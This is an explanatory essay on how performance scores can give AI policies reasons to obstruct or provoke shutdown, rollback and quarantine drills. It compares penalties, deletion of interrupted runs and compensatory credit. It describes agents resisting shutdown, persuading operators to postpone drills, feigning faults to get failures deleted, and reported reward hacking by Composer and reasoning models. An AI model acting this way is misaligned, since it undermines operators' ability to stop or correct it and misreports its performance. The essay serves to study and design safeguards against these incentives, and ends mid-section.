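# Keeping shutdown, rollback and quarantine drills out of an AI policy's performance score

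## Why a stopped policy has a reason to resist

Developers train many AI systems by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Operators also need to be able to stop such a system, restore an earlier version, or cut it off from other systems. They have to practise these procedures, because an untested one may fail when someone needs it. But a system completes no work during a drill. If the score counts completed work, a system that avoids or delays the drill scores higher than one that allows it, so training or selection on that score favours avoidance and delay. The problem is how to keep drills from lowering a system's score without rewarding the system for causing them.

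### Policy, reward and score

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions, and in current systems it is usually a trained neural network. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a loop in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, the system updates its internal state, and the policy picks again. A run, or episode, is one stretch of this loop from start to finish. A reward function assigns a number to each action in its situation, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase the expected sum of these numbers. A value estimate is a prediction of how much reward is still to come from a given situation.

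Later rewards usually count for less. The standard sum, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) sets it out, is the discounted return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. An agent that earns the same reward R at every step forever has a return of R/(1 − γ), which is 10R at γ = 0.9 and 100R at γ = 0.99. Murphy also interprets discounting as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the interaction ends at the next one. With γ near 1, most of the return comes from steps far ahead, and a shutdown would remove all of those steps.

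It is easy to run together the recorded score, the training reward and the policy's learned goal.

- The recorded score is the figure that developers write down for how well a policy does its task. They use it to compare versions and to decide which one to keep.
- The training reward is the number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. It may equal the recorded score, or it may come from some other test.
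- The learned goal is whatever outcome the trained policy steers towards, if it steers towards any.

Suppose an office agent was trained with a reward for passing automated checks, and its owner now ranks versions of it by tasks finished per week. A drill held after training doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but it does lower the weekly count, so an owner who always keeps the version with the highest count will tend to keep one that avoids drills.

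The learned goal is much harder to establish than the other two. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a policy trained with reward need not learn to pursue it. Reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to it, and these may not include pursuing reward. If a robot earns reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin, training may give it habits for handling rubbish without making it pursue the reward signal. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for anything that reliably accompanies it. If the place an agent has to reach is also the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as reaching that place. Turner compares this to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it.

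Some trained models do, however, change their behavior according to what they believe the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same model on invented documents that made opposite claims about what the grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. These results count against Turner's expectation that reward will seldom be a main motive,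 at least for models with this much training. They don't show whether the model wants a high grade for its own sake or as a means to something else. The difference hardly matters for drills, because either kind of policy has reason to obstruct them if it has learned that the grader rewards obstruction.

### What an interruption takes away

An interruption is any outside intervention that stops a policy or overrides its actions during a run. Shutdown, rollback and quarantine are all interruptions, and they differ in what the policy loses.

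Shutdown prevents a policy from doing future work, whether for an hour or permanently. It is not always obvious what should stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper that set out much of the theory of shutdown, describes an agent that receives the shutdown signal halfway through constructing a building. Letting go of its heavy machinery at once may endanger people nearby, but if it has to dismantle what it has begun, parts of the agent must stay active for hours or days.

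Rollback replaces the current version of the policy with an earlier one, which continues the work, so the total may barely change. The newer version has a reason to resist only if its score or its goal depends on staying in place. Its score does if the older version is slower, or if tasks finished after the rollback count towards the older version's record. Its goal can too, because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent built to maximise one measure of success will give a low rating, by that measure, to a future in which it maximises something else. This holds even when the agent has correctly worked out that its programmers meant to give it the other measure. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of an AI whose only goal is to fill the world with titanium cubes. Such an AI has reason to keep that goal,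 even if it doesn't value its own stability, because a world that contains an agent devoted to titanium cubes will end up with more of them.

Quarantine takes away a policy's access to tools, data or other systems, while the policy keeps running or waits. The amount of work lost depends on how much of it needs the missing access. An agent that finishes five tasks an hour, two of which require an outside network, loses 20 tasks in a ten-hour quarantine from that network.

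Operators may shut down, roll back or quarantine a policy as a drill or for cause. A drill tests or maintains the means of control, and the policy has done nothing wrong. In a stop for cause, the policy was doing something wrong or seemed about to. Orseau and Armstrong give examples of both in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their framework covers a robot that an operator halts on the verge of a cliff. It doesn't cover a machine that someone interrupts every night at 2 a.m. for an hour, which they leave as an open problem. They note that such a machine should not only tolerate the pause but also arrange its current tasks so that the pause does little damage.

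The distinction matters for scoring because a drill provides no evidence of how good the policy is. Two equally able agents can end the week with different totals only because one of them had a drill. A stop for cause does provide evidence about the policy, but people disagree about whether it should lower the score. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) makes the related, more general point that the behaviour people should want from an agent depends on the circumstances in which someone asks it to stop.

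### A drill that costs ten tasks

An agent that completes 5 tasks an hour finishes 200 in an undisturbed 40-hour run. A two-hour shutdown drill reduces the total to 190. Suppose the agent can obstruct the drill by giving up one task, perhaps by starting a long job that the operators will not want to interrupt. It then finishes 199 tasks, nine more than if it had complied, and the recorded score does not show the reason for the difference.

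Obstruction does not have to be reliable to pay. If it lowers the chance of a drill from g to f, the drill costs L tasks and the obstruction costs c, it raises the expected total whenever

(g − f) × L > c

With L = 10 and c = 1, obstruction raises the policy's expected score if it cuts the probability of a drill by more than 0.1. Trying to block an otherwise certain drill is therefore worthwhile even if the attempt fails four times out of five.

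Thornley (2024) proves a more general result about agents with preferences in *The shutdown problem*. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one, and its choice affects only the probability of a press. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers the outcome where the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and an agent with the opposite preference will reliably try to cause one. Two of the conditions are that the agent plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares about what tampering leads to but not about tampering itself.

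Thornley also shows that a more patient agent will give up more to resist being stopped. In the running example, suppose the drill is 20 hours away, the agent must give up one task now to obstruct it, and the agent discounts by the hour. At γ = 0.99, the two hours the drill would take are worth about 8.1 tasks in present terms, so the agent gains by obstructing. At γ = 0.95 they are worth about 3.5 tasks, and obstructing still pays off. At γ = 0.85 they are worth less than half a task, so the agent does better to let the drill go ahead. Making agents impatient is a poor remedy, however, because an agent that gives so little weight to the next day is of little use for a 40-hour job.

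All of this treats the agent as a planner. Obstruction can also spread through training without any plan or goal behind it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked out how the average level of a trait changes when a training step makes some outputs likelier and others rarer. For a trait that an observer can read off the output itself, the change is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

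where s measures how much of the trait an output shows and ω is the factor by which the step multiplies that output's probability. This is the selection term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection shifts the average of a trait from one generation to the next. A trait grows if outputs that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not the reward mentions it. Soubki and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint attached. They rewarded correct answers only. When the training hints were right half the time or more, the models ended up following almost every wrong hint in the evaluation.

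Obstruction is tied more closely to the score than those hints were, because it produces the extra tasks itself. Suppose that one run in ten obstructs, by accident or otherwise, and that each round of training reweights runs in proportion to their scores. The odds of obstruction then rise by a factor of 199/190 per round, an increase of under 5%, and obstructive runs are in the majority after 48 rounds. The danger is absent in two cases. Soubki and colleagues note that a trait cannot grow if no output displays it, even if it would correlate with reward. And if no drill falls within a scored run, obstructing one earns nothing.

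Whether a capable agent would decide to obstruct a stop by reasoning from its goals is more contested. The usual argument is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so an agent with almost any goal will avoid shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some current language models resist shutdown in some tests, but objects to the general step. An agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences, and staying on can serve one goal without being what its goals favour overall. This objection seems right and weakens the argument from goals. It does not affect the argument from selection, because training that makes runs scoring 199 more common than runs scoring 190 will do so whatever the policy's goals are.

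### The robot that stays indoors

A policy can respond to interruptions without resisting anyone. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that can either stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in, for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because it is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and when it rains during a trip outside, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it in, and the robot gets no reward for that trip.

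A trip outside is now worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for a sorting job. A robot that learns from these rewards will learn to stay inside. Sorting becomes the better choice once the chance of a shutdown passes 40%, because at 40% a trip is also worth 1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.6.

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the operator has specified the task and its reward correctly. The problem arises because the learning algorithm treats human intervention as part of the task, like the weight of the boxes, when it should treat it as external. The robot doesn't disable anything or deceive anyone, so an inspector who searched its logs would find no tampering. The owner would see only that the robot seems to prefer sorting. Drills could have the same effect. If operators usually test their shutdown procedure during a certain kind of work because that work is easy to pause, agents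 that choose their own tasks will drift away from that work.

### What it means to accept correction

Soares and colleagues use the word *corrigible* for an agent that cooperates with correction by the people responsible for it. They require at least four things of such an agent:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
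3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct or stop the system, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents.

The obstructive agent in the 40-hour example fails the first condition, and it also fails the second if it misleads the operators about why it cannot stop now. The warehouse robot arguably passes all four, since it lets people switch it off whenever they like and has only arranged its day so that they seldom need to. But it fails a further requirement that Soares and colleagues add for the special case of a shutdown button. They ask for an agent that shuts down on command, has no incentive to prevent or cause the button press, builds only new agents that obey the same command, and *otherwise* pursues its ordinary task as well as it can. The robot no longer pursues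 its task as well as it can, so a scoring rule that removes the motive for sabotage can still leave a policy doing the wrong work.

Other writers set different requirements. Thornley asks only that the agent shut down when someone presses the button, leave the button alone, and pursue its goals competently the rest of the time. Thorstad drops the ban on causing a shutdown, arguing that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage people to stop it.

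### Penalties and bonuses

Penalizing resistance still leaves the agent with a reason to avoid drills. In the running example, the operators could deduct 20 tasks whenever the agent blocks a drill. Blocking would then yield 179 tasks, compared with 190 for compliance, so the agent would stop blocking. But a drill still lowers its total by ten tasks, so it gains from anything that prevents the drill without counting as blocking. It could persuade the operators that this is a bad week for a drill. If persuading them lowers the total by one task and the drill moves to a date after the run ends, the total is 199 again, with no deduction. The operators can extend the penalty to persuasion, but the agent can then gain nine tasks by using a similar method that the new wording doesn't cover. The resistance shifts from the drill itself to the decisions that lead to it, where it is harder to see and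 to define.

Soares and colleagues reject penalties. A penalty for deception, they argue, gives an agent a reason to search for ways of influencing its programmers that fall outside the definition of deception, and code that runs such a search is dangerous even if everyone expects the search to fail. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. Højmark and colleagues have a related worry that punishing a bad action in training may teach a model what graders reward in that particular setting without changing its underlying preferences. Soares and colleagues acknowledge that making a weak agent stop at the press of a button is straightforward. Penalties can still be useful against a simple system with few options, but they fail as the agent's options outgrow the list of forbidden ones.

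The other remedy is to credit the run for tasks lost to the drill. Suppose a drill loses the agent ten tasks, which lowers its score from 200 to 190. A credit of 5 brings the score to 195, which is still less than the 199 it would get by obstructing the drill. A credit of 15 brings it to 205, which is more than an undisturbed run would get, so the agent gains by prompting a drill when none is due. It might feign a fault, or behave just oddly enough to worry someone.

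Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this in a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses, the agent gets the ordinary value of its work. If somebody presses and it shuts down, it gets a fixed payoff C. Now give it a manipulative option that costs χ in ordinary value and lowers the chance of a press by δ. The option is worth taking whenever

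C < v − (p/δ) × χ

where v is the value of the work after the manipulation and p is the chance that nobody would have pressed anyway. So for any such option there is some payoff low enough to make resistance worthwhile. A mirror-image theorem shows that a high enough payoff makes it worthwhile to provoke the press.

The running example fits this model if the drill has an even chance of happening and C is the whole score recorded for a drilled run. If the agent can rule out the drill by giving up one task, then v = 199, p = δ = 0.5 and χ = 1, and it gains by obstructing if C is below 198. If it can make the drill certain, it gains by doing so if C is above 200. Between 198 and 200 it gains from neither, but only because obstruction lowers its score. If obstruction took a tenth of a task, the lower limit would be 199.8. For an agent skilled enough to manipulate its operators with almost no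 loss, C would have to match the undisturbed score almost exactly to make the agent indifferent to whether the stop happens.

Giving an agent too much reward for being shut down is probably worse than giving it too little. An agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button depends on people to press it, and people press it when something goes wrong. Soares and colleagues warn that if the reward is large enough, such an agent might cause harm to get itself shut down. Thorstad would welcome stops in which an agent prevents a catastrophe by encouraging people to stop it. Those cases are different because the danger exists before the incentive does.

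Even an exact balance does not last. A credit of ten tasks offsets a two-hour drill for an agent that completes five tasks an hour. If a fault slows the agent to three an hour, it loses only six tasks to the drill and the credit leaves it four ahead, so it has reason to seek drills just when it is doing badly. If it speeds up to eight an hour, it loses sixteen tasks and again has reason to obstruct the drill. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes the same instability in terms of an agent's goals. Equalising the two payoffs works for a moment, but after the next setback the agent tries to press the shutdown button. To hold the balance, operators would have to recalculate the credit at every stop from the score the agent could then have expected, which is the idea behind compensatory reward. Leaving the interrupted run out of the score altogether takes less work.

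## Deleting interrupted runs from the score

To delete an interruption, operators mark the time it took and leave that time out when they compute the score. They don't have to estimate what the agent would have earned. Deletion works when interruptions are unrelated to how the work is going, but otherwise it can favour worse policies. It also has no effect on some kinds of score.

### Totals and rates

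Leaving two idle hours out of a total doesn't change it, because the agent finished no tasks in them. The agent in the running example still records 190 tasks if it allows the drill and 199 if it obstructs the drill. Leaving out the whole run is worse, because if the owner adds up a year of weekly runs, allowing one drill lowers the total by the full 200 tasks of an undisturbed run instead of by ten.

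A rate behaves differently. Suppose the owner divides the tasks by the counted hours:

- Drill allowed: 190/38 = 5 tasks an hour
- Drill obstructed: 199/40 = 4.975 tasks an hour

An undisturbed run also scores 5, so the drill costs the agent nothing, and obstructing it costs slightly more than nothing.

The margin is small, though, and it depends on when the operators count the drill as starting and ending. If the agent needs twelve minutes to restart and those minutes count, it finishes 189 tasks in 38 hours, or 4.974 per hour, and it would again score higher by obstructing the drill. The operators can extend the deleted period until the agent is back at work. But if the agent decides when it is ready, it can keep unproductive time out of the count by reporting late.

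A rate also depends on which hours the drill removes. Suppose the agent finishes six tasks an hour for 30 hours and two an hour for ten hours of tedious work. It still averages five. A two-hour drill during the tedious work raises its rate to 196/38, or 5.16, and a drill during the fast work lowers it to 188/38, or 4.95. An agent that can influence the timing can therefore raise its rate by steering drills towards its slow hours.

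### When the kept runs are a fair sample

A short derivation gives the size of this effect for whole runs. Let R be the result a run would have had without a drill. Let D be 1 if the run contains a drill and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the probability of a drill. The true average is E[R], and the average over the kept runs is

E[R(1 − D)] / (1 − p)

The covariance of R and D measures whether drills tend to fall on good runs or bad ones. By definition, Cov(R, D) = E[RD] − pE[R]. Replacing E[RD] in the numerator turns it into (1 − p)E[R] − Cov(R, D), so

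kept average − true average = −Cov(R, D) / (1 − p)

If drills fall mostly on bad runs, the covariance is negative and the score is too high. If they fall mostly on good runs, perhaps because operators wait for a calm moment, the score is too low. If drills are independent of how well a run is going, the covariance is zero and deleting interrupted runs is fair on average, although with few runs one policy can still score higher than another by chance.

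Survey statisticians have the same problem with people who do not answer. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) notes, following work by Bethlehem from 1988, that the bias depends on the covariance between people's answers and their probability of responding. Operators cannot calculate this covariance from their own records, because they never see R for a run they interrupted. *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that, for missing data in general, the observed data alone cannot show whether the gaps depend on the missing outcomes. Anyone who assumes they do not has to justify that from knowledge of how the gaps arose. For drills, that means knowing how operators chose the times, and random scheduling is the obvious way to make the assumption true.

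Deletion works in one well-known test. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small grid in which an agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The direct route crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the run ends at 100 steps. A longer route includes a button that disables the tile. The agent receives the ordinary reward, but Leike and colleagues judge it by a hidden score that counts only uninterrupted runs. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives hidden scores of 42 for the eight-step direct route and 38 for the twelve-step detour to the button. The ordinary reward reverses this order because a frozen run earns −100, so the direct route averages 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × (−100) = −29, below the detour's 38.

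The hidden score is fair here because a coin toss decides whether the agent is frozen, and the agent's earlier actions don't affect the toss. Leike and colleagues still call it an imperfect approximation. It can fail if the agent knows in advance whether an interruption is coming, and it can introduce a bias if developers use it as the training objective. An agent that knows a run will not count loses no score by neglecting the work or doing damage in that run.

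### Deleting failures

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80 of 100 runs. It triggers drills in ten of the 20 failing runs, perhaps by feigning a fault when the work goes badly. When the operators delete those ten runs, its score rises from 80% to 80/90, or 88.9%. The formula gives the same increase. With p at 0.1, the covariance is 0 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.08, so the kept average is too high by 0.08/0.9, or 8.9 percentage points. An owner who compares scores will keep this policy over a better, honest one that succeeds in 85 of 100 runs.

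Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran into this problem with its model Composer, which it trains on users' reactions. Composer calls tools, such as a command that reads a file. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the developers at first discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples. That fix suits invalid calls because they are always the model's own doing, but counting drills as negative examples would again give a model a reason to avoid them.

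Language models that run out of space for their answers provide more evidence. In training, developers usually set a maximum length, and an answer that reaches it stops before the model has given a result. Developers can mark such answers wrong or leave them out. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tried both on models that solve mathematics problems. They write the overall accuracy as a product:

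overall accuracy = share of answers that finish × accuracy of those that finish

In the example of the 100 runs, this is 0.9 × 0.889 = 0.8. A score that deletes interrupted runs measures only the accuracy of finished answers, so it doesn't fall just because fewer runs finish.

When He and colleagues marked unfinished answers wrong, overall accuracy rose over the first 100 training steps, mainly because the model learned to finish more often, while the accuracy of its finished answers fell sharply. When they left unfinished answers out, the accuracy of finished answers rose as intended, but overall accuracy declined and more and more answers hit the length limit. He and colleagues call this a form of reward hacking, in which the model exploits a gap between the reward and what its developers want. The model also gained no accuracy when they later gave it enough room to finish.

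*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) reports a similar pattern for coding models. Leaving out all unfinished answers pushed answer length towards the limit, and performance climbed quickly and then declined. Training went better when the developers left out only unfinished answers that were not incorrect and did not repeat themselves. For drills, the equivalent would be deleting a drilled run only if it was going acceptably when the drill began, but a policy that was doing badly would still have a reason to avoid the drill.

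Whether an answer reaches a length limit depends on how much the model writes, whereas operators decide when to hold a drill. These experiments therefore show what deleting interrupted runs does when a policy has a lot of influence over its interruptions. A policy with little influence should drift less.

Deleting interrupted runs also discards data. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training language models, describes a run in which many good answers were long and regularly hit the length limit. Leaving them out discarded most of each batch. The training method learns by comparing several attempts at the same task, and too few attempts were left to differ from one another. Learning stalled, and the training loss didn't show why. The remedy was to raise the limit. Operators who hold a drill in every weekly run would have nothing left to score if they deleted every interrupted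 run.

### How deletion can reverse a choice

Deleting interrupted runs can mislead a policy even if the policy does nothing to provoke the interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, and they point to a small example. An agent starts in state s₀ and chooses between actions a and b. Action b leads to a reward of 1/2 one step later, so with a discount factor of γ it is worth γ/2.

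Action a leads to state s₁, and from there the agent moves by chance to either s₃ or s₄. The simplest numbers that give the example's values are a probability of 1/2 for each, a reward of 2/3 through s₄ and a reward of 0 through s₃. State s₁ is then worth 1/3 on average, and a is worth γ/3. The agent should choose b.

Now the operators interrupt the agent every time it enters s₃, and they erase the whole run from its history:

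1. Every remaining run that began with a went through s₄.
2. The learner concludes that s₁ always leads to s₄, and raises its estimate for s₁ from 1/3 to 2/3.
3. Its estimate for a rises from γ/3 to 2γ/3. Its estimate for b stays at γ/2.
4. The learner switches to a. Half its runs now end in an interruption, whereas none did under b.

The agent heads towards interruptions because interrupted runs don't count, so the operators have erased every bad outcome of *a* and kept every good one. It has no preference for being interrupted. The warehouse robot made the opposite mistake and stayed indoors because interrupted trips counted as failures.

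More data does not correct this error. The operators erase about half of the runs that begin with a, and each remaining run earns 2/3, whether there are 1,000 runs or a million. A larger sample reduces random error, but this error comes from which runs survive, so the learner's estimate converges on the wrong value.

Leaving some runs uninterrupted doesn't solve the problem either. If the operators interrupt in s₃ with a constant probability q below 1, the learner still sees what happens there. When s₃ and s₄ are equally likely, the estimate for s₁ settles at (2/3)/(2 − q). Whenever q is above 2/3, this estimate exceeds 1/2 and the learner prefers a.

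### Reweighting the runs that remain

If the operators know how likely they were to interrupt each kind of run, they can try to correct the sample. In the example of the 100 runs, half the failing runs disappeared, so counting each of the ten surviving failures twice gives the correct score of 80 successes out of 100. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting, because each surviving case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of surviving.

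The method fails if operators interrupt every run that reaches s₃, because no run through s₃ remains to count twice. It also needs the correct probabilities of interruption. Wang and colleagues estimate these from the data and show that their corrected estimate approaches the true value as data accumulates, even when the outcome affects which data are missing. But they cite an earlier proof that this kind of estimation is impossible without an auxiliary variable that provides further information about the missing cases. And if a policy learns to trigger drills in new circumstances, the probabilities that operators estimated last month no longer apply.

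Armstrong found in *Off-policy Monte Carlo agents with variable behaviour policies* that reweighting can fail even with known probabilities and unlimited runs of every kind. Off-policy Monte Carlo estimates how well one policy would do from runs made under another. It weights each run by how much more likely it would have been under the policy of interest. Here the policy of interest is the uninterrupted one, and the runs come from an agent that operators sometimes force to act differently.

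In Armstrong's counterexample, the uninterrupted agent chooses equally often between an action with reward −1 and an action with reward −3, so the true value is −2. Interruptions force the −3 action and become more frequent with time. On run n, the agent is free to choose with probability 1/(n log n). Runs with the −1 action become very rare, but each has a weight of n log n. At run 1,000 that weight is about 6,900, more than the combined weight of all earlier runs if each counted as 1. One such run is enough to throw off the whole estimate, and because these runs never stop occurring, the estimate never settles at −2.

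Armstrong proves that the method reaches the correct values if the agent's original policy can reach every situation and action, and the agent has an independent 1/log(n) chance of following that policy at each point in run n. That chance is about 14% at run 1,000 and 7% at run one million. Even when the estimate is right on average, its variance can be infinite. This happens, for instance, if an agent can repeat a rewarding loop and its chance of escaping interruption on each round is no higher than the chance that the loop continues.

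It also matters whether interruptions are independent of one another. Armstrong gives a case in which every run that reaches two particular points has an interruption at exactly one of them. The agent is never uninterrupted at both, so no weight can recover what it would have earned in such a run. Operators who always hold exactly one drill per run, at one of two fixed points, would create the same gap.

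### Deleting steps instead of runs

The problem in the s₃ example arises partly because the operators deleted too much. The agent moved from s₁ to s₃ before anyone interrupted it, so that move was valid evidence about where a leads. If the operators had deleted only what came after the interruption, the remaining data would still show that s₁ leads to s₃ half the time. The learner would need some uninterrupted visits to s₃ to estimate that state's value.

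In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) worked out when deleting single steps is safe if several agents learn side by side and one can learn from interruptions to another. In their example, Adam often brakes his self-driving car by hand, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns to follow too closely, since this stops Adam from slowing them both down.

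El Mhamdi and colleagues' remedy is to tell every agent when an interruption has occurred anywhere in the system, and to drop that step from what they all learn. They prove that the remaining steps have the same outcome probabilities as steps in a system without interruptions. The proof requires that the chance of an interruption depend only on the situation and the actions, not on what happens next. If operators delete steps according to where they lead, they can remove a state from what the agent learns about the world, as happened with s₃.

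This condition is easier to meet than full independence. Operators may interrupt more often in difficult situations, as long as they decide before the outcome of the step. But the result covers agents that learn from one step at a time. It helps little when the score is a single grade at the end of a run, because an interrupted run has no grade and neither do its steps.

### Counting time steps in the cart-pole experiments

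Deletion can also distort experiments that test whether interruptions affect a learner. Möhn's notebook *Outdated*, since replaced by a revised version, tested two standard learning algorithms, Sarsa and Q-learning, on cart-pole, a task in which a cart moves left or right along a track to keep a pole upright. In one version of the task, the run ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre. If the learners came to avoid interruptions, the cart should have spent more time on the left than in the ordinary version. Möhn at first reported that interrupted Sarsa spent four to six times as many time steps on the left as uninterrupted Sarsa, and that interrupted Q-learning spent two to three times as many as uninterrupted Q-learning.

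Möhn's counting method could have produced a difference by itself. Möhn counted all time steps within 1.0 units of the centre, on either side. An uninterrupted cart could cross the line at 1.0 and come back, and the steps after its return counted, many of them on the right. An interrupted cart's run ended once it crossed, so it had no such steps. Two learners that behaved identically up to the line would therefore have had different totals, and the interrupted one would have seemed to avoid the right.

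Möhn corrected this by stopping the count at the first crossing in both versions. This makes the comparison fairer, but both figures are still biased. Runs that drift right end early in the count, while runs that drift left can contribute up to 500 steps, so even a learner with no preference will appear to lean left. Only the difference between the two versions can be evidence about the effect of interruptions.

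That difference turned out to be small and unstable. The first notebook lists eight comparisons from further runs, and in three of them the interrupted learner spent relatively more time on the right. For the revised notebook, Möhn used ten times as much data and measured the cart's average position, with negative numbers to the left of the centre:

| Algorithm | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Difference |
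|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.056 | −0.116 | −0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 | −0.160 | −0.087 |

Both averages moved left, as expected of learners that avoid interruption, but the positions had standard deviations between 0.37 and 0.49. Möhn withdrew the original conclusion, reported having more questions than answers, and asked whether discarding the steps after a crossing was enough to make the uninterrupted version a good baseline.

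## Crediting a stopped run with what it would have earned

Operators can estimate what the agent would have earned without the drill and add the difference between that and its actual earnings to the score, instead of deleting the interrupted work. The idea goes back to *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), which describes a hypothetical AI rigged with explosives and a person ready to detonate them. The threat alone doesn't make the AI safe, because the AI can take control of the explosives or the person. But if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as carrying on, it would have no reason to interfere with either.

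Armstrong's method is to edit the AI's utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. Take all the outcomes that share the same history up to the moment when the explosives either go off or don't. Then change the value of each outcome with an explosion:

new value = old value − average value with an explosion + average value without one

Both groups now have the same average. Nobody has to define misbehaviour or understand what the AI values, which matters because Armstrong has in mind utility functions too complicated for people to follow.

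### The credit in symbols

Soares and colleagues put this idea into their model of the shutdown button. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, restate it with these symbols:

- π₁ is the part of the policy that acts before any instruction arrives.
- H is the human's instruction: 1 means carry on and 0 means stop.
- Rᴺ is the normal reward, which the agent gets for its task.
- Rˢ is the shutdown reward, which it gets for stopping properly when told to.
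- E[Rᴺ | H = 1] is the normal reward the agent can expect if the instruction is to carry on, and E[Rˢ | H = 0] is the shutdown reward it can expect if the instruction is to stop.

The compensatory reward is

f(π₁) = E[Rᴺ | H = 1] − E[Rˢ | H = 0]

The agent receives Rᴺ if it carries on and Rˢ + f(π₁) if someone stops it. (Carey and Everitt's algorithm prints Rᴺ + f in the second case. This looks like a slip, since the two cases have equal expected reward only with Rˢ, which Soares and colleagues use.) The first term of the credit adds the reward the agent would expect from carrying on, so it has no incentive to prevent a stop. The second subtracts the reward it expects for stopping, so it has no incentive to cause one. The credit is the same whatever the agent does after the instruction, so only Rˢ affects its behaviour from then on, and it shuts down.

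In the running example, an undisturbed run completes 200 tasks and a run with a drill completes 190, so the credit is 10 tasks. Obstructing the drill loses one task.

| Credit | Score if the agent allows the drill | Score if it obstructs the drill |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 198 | 199 |
| 10 | 200 | 199 |
| 12 | 202 | 199 |

A credit of 8 rewards the agent for resisting a drill. With a credit of 12, a drilled run scores two tasks more than an undisturbed one, so the agent gains by provoking a drill if it loses fewer than two tasks in doing so.

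A fixed credit of 10 would be wrong as soon as the agent's speed changed. Soares and colleagues note that a longer run therefore needs a separate credit for every history that could precede a stop.

If the credit is correct, the agent gains nothing by changing the chance of a drill. It scores 200 if it leaves the drill alone, whether or not the drill happens. If it gives up a task to obstruct the drill, it scores 199 even when the attempt fails, because the operators then calculate its credit from an undisturbed total of 199. Soares and colleagues prove in general that the agent will not accept any loss in its ordinary work to make a press of the shutdown button more or less likely.

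The proof assumes that the credit equals the true expectation, but operators have to estimate it, and an agent that can influence the estimate has a new way to gain. Suppose operators project the credit from the agent's speed in the hour before the drill. An agent that saves up easy tasks and finishes eight in that hour receives a credit of 16, though it lost only ten to the drill. An average over undisturbed runs of similar work is harder for the agent to inflate.

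The credit also depends on where the estimate starts. Suppose that before each drill, operators move the agent to a slow test machine where it can finish only one task an hour. If they estimate from that point, a two-hour drill earns a credit of 2, and the agent still has reason to avoid the test machine. Carey explains in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that if the credit equals what the agent expects to earn once it has reached the state where people can shut it down, it may still steer around that state. The alternative is to credit what it would have earned by avoiding shutdown.

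Operators also need some runs without a drill to make these estimates. Armstrong recommends letting a random event, such as a quantum measurement, decide whether a drill happens, partly because an AI might otherwise work out in advance that one of the outcomes is impossible, and the correction would then involve dividing zero by zero. Operators who hold a drill in every run have the same problem, because they never see an undisturbed run.

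*Absolutist AI* (2023) calls balancing this kind of indifference near-impossible. It instead proposes an agent that prefers to keep running but recognises duties to comply with shutdown and not to interfere with the button. It accepts that such an agent would have a motive to find loopholes in its duties, which is the same weakness that penalties have. An exact balance is hard to achieve, but a small error in the credit gives the agent little incentive to seek or avoid being stopped.

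### Runs that end and runs that are cut off

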